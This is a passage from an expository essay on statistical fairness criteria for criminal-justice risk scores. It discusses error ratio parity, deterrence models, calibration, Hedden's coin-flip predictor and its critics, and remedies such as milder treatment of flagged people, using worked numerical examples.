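Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, rather than the false positive rate alone, and calls equality on this measure *error ratio parity*. Airport screeners accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, while criminal courts accept many wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction, and the ratio seems to show which approach a system takes. She says the system appears to treat "blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen", since the ratio in ProPublica's figures is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

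Error ratio parity can conflict with predictive equality. Lowering group B's threshold to 40% gave groups A and B the same false positive rate, but the error ratio was then 0.36 in group A and 0.53 in group B.

Hellman concedes that the appearance of a double standard is misleading, because the ratio also depends on how many high-risk people each group contains. Unequal ratios are therefore not unfair in themselves. But when the worse-off group has suffered discrimination in the past, she thinks unequal ratios give officials a reason to spend more on checking the data and to ask why the base rates differ.

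Even accurate data can raise a moral problem, which Hellman calls *compounding injustice*. Suppose black pupils leave school early more often because their schools are worse, and leaving early predicts reoffending. Using education in a risk score then makes people suffer again for having had bad schools. Similarly, a parole board might correctly predict that victims of child abuse are more likely to reoffend. If it keeps them in prison for that reason, it adds to the wrong already done to them.

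This is a good reason to hesitate before using certain predictors, but it supports predictive equality only loosely. Equalising false positive rates by race would raise the threshold for black defendants who went to good schools but not for white defendants who went to bad ones. The complaint also applies to people who would reoffend, since someone who reoffends partly because of childhood abuse has been harmed by the same injustice.

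### When people choose whether to offend

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, start from the aim of reducing crime and also arrive at equal error rates. In their model, people consider how likely they are to be punished before deciding whether to commit a crime, so base rates can change, whereas most work on fairness treats them as fixed.

What deters people is how much committing the crime adds to their chance of punishment. If courts punished everyone, guilty or not, the threat would give nobody a reason to obey the law. With TPR for 1 − FNR, a person commits the crime if

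TPR − FPR ≤ (gain from the crime − gain from staying honest) / cost of being punished.

The left side is the deterrent. The right side can differ between groups, for example because one group has worse job prospects. But in every group a larger deterrent can only reduce crime, so the court should make TPR − FPR as large as possible.

Suppose that the evidence in a case depends only on what the person did:

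| Evidence | Innocent people | Guilty people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 20% |
| Medium | 20% | 30% |
| Strong | 10% | 50% |

The deterrent is 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points if the court punishes only on strong evidence, and 80 − 30 = 50 points if it also punishes on medium evidence. The second rule is therefore better in every group, with a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 20% in each.

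A single risk threshold, by contrast, can weaken the deterrent in the group that offends less. Suppose that 20% of group G and 5% of group H offend under the best rule. Someone with medium evidence against them is then 27% likely to be guilty if they are in group G, but only 7% likely if they are in group H. A court that punishes anyone who is at least 20% likely to be guilty will therefore accept medium evidence in group G but require strong evidence in group H. The deterrent in group H falls to 40 points, so more of its members may offend.

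This court treats a group's crime rate as evidence against each of its members. Jung and colleagues point out that individuals have no control over that rate, so using it only distorts their incentives. In their model, the rule that minimises crime ignores group membership and applies the same standard to everyone's evidence. In general, neither a single risk threshold nor equal PPV minimises crime.

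The result depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the evidence is equally informative in every group. If the evidence is noisier for one group, the best rule will generally have unequal error rates, and forcing the false positive rates to match can increase crime. It also assumes that people know the rule and respond to it, although the model allows for some who would never offend and some who always would.

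In an extension, police choose how heavily to inspect each group, and the best rule equalises error rates only among those inspected. If police inspected 40% of innocent people in one group and 10% in another, with a false positive rate of 30% among those inspected in each group, they would punish 12% of all innocent people in the first group and 3% in the second.

The model assumes that the court cares only about reducing crime, and this is the assumption most at odds with the usual case for predictive equality. Wrongful punishment matters in the model only because it weakens deterrence. In the example, the best rule punishes three in ten innocent people. A court that also cared about sparing innocent people might need a different standard for each group, because the groups could respond differently to deterrence.

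The model also suits trials and fraud investigations better than bail decisions, because a risk score based on age and criminal record contains little that a defendant can still change. But Jung and colleagues do show that the case for a single risk threshold is weaker if the threshold affects how many people offend.

### Did anyone get worse treatment?

Long argues that a gap in false positive rates doesn't show that any innocent person was treated worse. His example is a teacher grading papers from two discussion sections. Each paper deserves an A or a B, and one in five of the Bs the teacher gives is a mistake.

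| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Undeserved Bs | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 2 / 20 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, gets an undeserved B. He complains that good students in his section were four times as likely to get one as good students in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have graded the same paper the same way. Long argues that if unequal rates give nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody can complain that they make the procedure unfair to their group.

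He then supposes that the teacher grades Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs, three of them undeserved. The false positive rate there is still only 15%, but Filbert would now have a reason to prefer Section 2, where the rate is 40%. So the false positive rate can be a poor guide to which group is treated more harshly.

This argument is convincing for the papers, because the teacher ignores which section a student belongs to, but it is less convincing when group membership affects the score. In the crime example with a single risk threshold, innocent people with medium evidence against them are punished if they belong to group G but not if they belong to group H, so those in G have an obvious reason to wish they were in H. Long could answer that their complaint is about the use of group membership, not the false positive rate. That seems right, but then his argument doesn't show that every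 calibrated system is fair.

COMPAS is harder to classify. It doesn't use race as an input, but race can affect the inputs it does use, such as arrests. A black defendant could reasonably suspect that they would have scored lower if they had been white.

Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. If a community has many people in jail who don't need to be there, each further wrongful detention may do more harm, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining members of that community. He also accepts that a gap in false positive rates can be a symptom of miscalibrated scores or of inequality in society.

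### Equal treatment as one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel hold that fairness usually means treating people with similar risks similarly, which a court fails to do when it sets a separate threshold for each group. The court could hardly justify separate thresholds to a person in jail by pointing to the average treatment of innocent people in each group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel don't think calibration alone makes a decision fair. A bank could judge applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. Its scores might be calibrated, but it would refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore also require risk estimates to be as accurate as possible. They allow exceptions where a decision's wider effects outweigh its immediate ones. For example, different lending standards for different groups might improve the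 distribution of wealth in the long run. Deterrence of the kind Jung and colleagues describe would presumably be another exception.

Wu and colleagues argue that treating similar people similarly can't be enough for fairness, because a model that gives everyone the same outcome also does this. The same objection applies to predictive equality, since such a model has the same false positive rate for every group.

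*Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) gives a more troubling example. Every member of one group has a 51% risk of reoffending, and every member of the other has a 49% risk. With a threshold of 50%, the false positive rates are 100% and 0%, even though the base rates are only two points apart.

If each group has 100 members, the single threshold makes 98 errors, while flagging everyone or nobody would make 100. Someone who gives no weight to equal false positive rates must therefore accept that avoiding two errors justifies flagging every innocent person in one group and none in the other. Many people would probably reject that, which suggests that equality deserves some weight. A defender of the single threshold could reply that no real model can distinguish a 51% risk from a 49% risk. That is a good practical answer, but it doesn't settle the moral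 question.

Menghani and colleagues propose a compromise, in which the allowed gap in false positive rates depends on how much the groups differ in risk:

gap in false positive rates ≤ m × gap in average risk among innocent people.

The multiplier m is the weight an agency gives to a false positive plus the weight it gives to a miss, divided by the weight it gives to unequal rates. The more the agency cares about equality, the smaller m is, and when m is zero the rule becomes predictive equality. The groups at 51% and 49% would pass only if m were at least 50. Groups A and B, which differ by 18.5 points in false positive rate and 18.7 points in average risk, would pass if m were about 1. The compromise therefore separates the two cases well, but someone still has to decide how bad unequal rates are.

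### A fair predictor of coin flips

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to show that unequal false positive rates can't be unfair in themselves. He imagines a predictor that nobody could reasonably call unfair. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

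| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 / 10 = 30% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1 / 10 = 10% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9 / 12 = 75% | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Average score when the coin lands tails | 31% | 48% |

Hedden considers 11 statistical criteria, and this predictor violates all of them except calibration. The false positive rates differ even though the base rates are equal, as in groups C and D. Yet the predictor ignores the rooms, uses only relevant information and can't be improved. Hedden concludes that none of the ten violated criteria is necessary for fairness. He also thinks that the predictor is perfectly fair, and that violating these criteria is therefore not even slightly unfair in itself.

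He acknowledges that race differs from a room in important ways, since nobody has been oppressed for being in Room 2 and the room doesn't affect the coin. His conclusion is also mainly about predictions, not the decisions people make with them. He lists different risk thresholds for different groups as one possible response to injustice. So someone could accept his argument and still support equal false positive rates as a detention policy, but not on the grounds that the predictor was unfair.

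### Replies to Hedden

An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that a coin's label is information about that person's own coin, whereas machine learning predicts one person's behaviour from data about other people. Hedden's paper contains a partial answer, an example in which people are assigned to rooms at random and any calibrated model predicts reoffending or loan defaults. The false positive rates may again differ between rooms, but the model isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. The example addresses the source of the data, but it doesn't cover groups that, unlike rooms, influence people's lives and the records about them.

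A defender of predictive equality could reply that it applies only to groups that matter socially, such as races and sexes. A version of Long's caving example in which nobody knows people's heights is a problem for this reply. The organiser excludes anyone with a long stride, because it suggests that they are too tall. Men are taller on average, so the rule wrongly excludes 40 of the 80 men who are short enough, but only 20 of the 100 women who are. The false positive rate is 50% for men and 20% for women, yet the rule doesn't seem unfair to men.

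The defender could limit the criterion further, to gaps caused by past injustice, which is close to Hellman's position. But then the real objection is to the injustice, and the false positive rate mainly helps us find it.

Calibration has its own difficulties. In a variation of Hedden's example, the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that those in one room land heads 10% of the time and those in the other 30%. A calibrated predictor has to judge people by their room, because a predictor that ignores the rooms will give everyone the same score, which will be wrong for at least one room. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and allow the predictor to use the room, but recognises that this may be a genuine dilemma.

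Other philosophers have tried to reconcile the criteria by weakening calibration. One weaker condition, base rate tracking, roughly requires differences in average scores to match differences in base rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that even this condition is incompatible with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

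In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) had more success with a condition they call *spanning*, which is compatible with equalized odds. Spanning only requires each group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores given to its members (Nielsen and Stewart 2024, *Spanning in and Spacing out?*). This is a weak requirement. Groups A and B have base rates of 40% and 19%, so a system could satisfy it by randomly giving members of both groups scores of 10% or 60%.

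This work doesn't resolve the main dispute about predictive equality, because calibrated scores are already compatible with equal false positive rates. The moral conflict is between equal false positive rates for innocent people and equal treatment of people with the same estimated risk, and weakening calibration doesn't remove it.

### Changing what happens to the people flagged

A third position is that the punishment should change rather than the metric. Hellman agrees with Sandra Mayson that a higher false positive rate among black defendants would matter less if a high score led to support instead of jail. Wu and colleagues likewise include need-based decisions as one of the three pillars of their 2025 framework for criminal justice. Long goes further and says that the fairest course is often to abolish a procedure, and he thinks this is plausibly true of most pretrial detention.

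Milder treatment doesn't always reduce the inequality, though. Suppose a wrongful flag means 30 days in jail and w is 1. Averaged over all innocent people, the loss is 6 days in group A and 0.4 days in group B. Now suppose a milder measure prevents just as much crime but does half the harm to the person flagged, so w falls to 0.5. The best single threshold then flags the 40% band as well, and the false positive rates rise to 70% and 20%. The average loss rises to the equivalent of 10.5 days in jail in group A and 3 days in group B. Innocent people in both groups are worse off on average, and the gap between the groups grows from 5.6 to 7.5 days.

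If the court kept the old threshold, the milder measure would halve the harm in both groups. An agency that replaces jail with supervision should therefore check that it isn't supervising many people whom it would previously have left alone.

Another option is to improve the predictions. Hellman suggests letting a model use race to determine which other facts it counts. For example, if unstable housing predicted reoffending among white defendants but not black ones, the model could count it only for white defendants.

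Hedden compares the wider problem to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but take a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. A city could exempt poor drivers, but he thinks it would be better to keep the charge and cut taxes for everyone on a low income. Similarly, a government could leave an accurate predictor alone and address injustice through criminal justice reform or reparations. He admits that such remedies may be unavailable, since the company that designs a risk score can't change the tax system and voters may reject reparations. In that case, he thinks there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor because of its effects.

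That concession matters for an agency that already uses a score to detain people. The agency may have no power to fund services or reform schools, but it controls the threshold. The third position is the most attractive long-term answer, but it leaves open what the agency should do in the meantime.

### What would count as a counterexample?

Hedden says that one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. The other positions also include claims that a suitable case could refute.

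| Position | What would count against it | Closest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness always requires equal false positive rates | A fair procedure with unequal rates | The coin flips and the caving trip |
| Unequal rates never make a procedure unfair in themselves | A case where a gap seems unfair although the scores are accurate and the threshold is the same for all | Groups at 51% and 49% risk |
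| Fairness requires calibration within groups | A fair predictor that isn't calibrated | Unlabelled coins, if ignoring the rooms is fair |
| Equal error rates minimise crime | Evidence that is more informative about one group, or people who don't respond to the chance of punishment | Jung and colleagues' own cases with noisier evidence |
| Unequal error ratios are a reason for suspicion | A gap that remains after a careful check finds accurate data and no past injustice | The caving trip |

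The coin flips and the caving trip are strong evidence against the claim that fairness always requires predictive equality. They are weaker evidence against the view that equality is one consideration that others can outweigh. Long and Hedden reject that view too, because they think unequal rates give no reason of fairness to change a threshold. The groups at 51% and 49% are the best test of this disagreement, because equalising their rates would add only two errors among 200 people. Anyone who would accept those two errors to avoid the gap gives equality some weight, even if they wouldn't accept many more.
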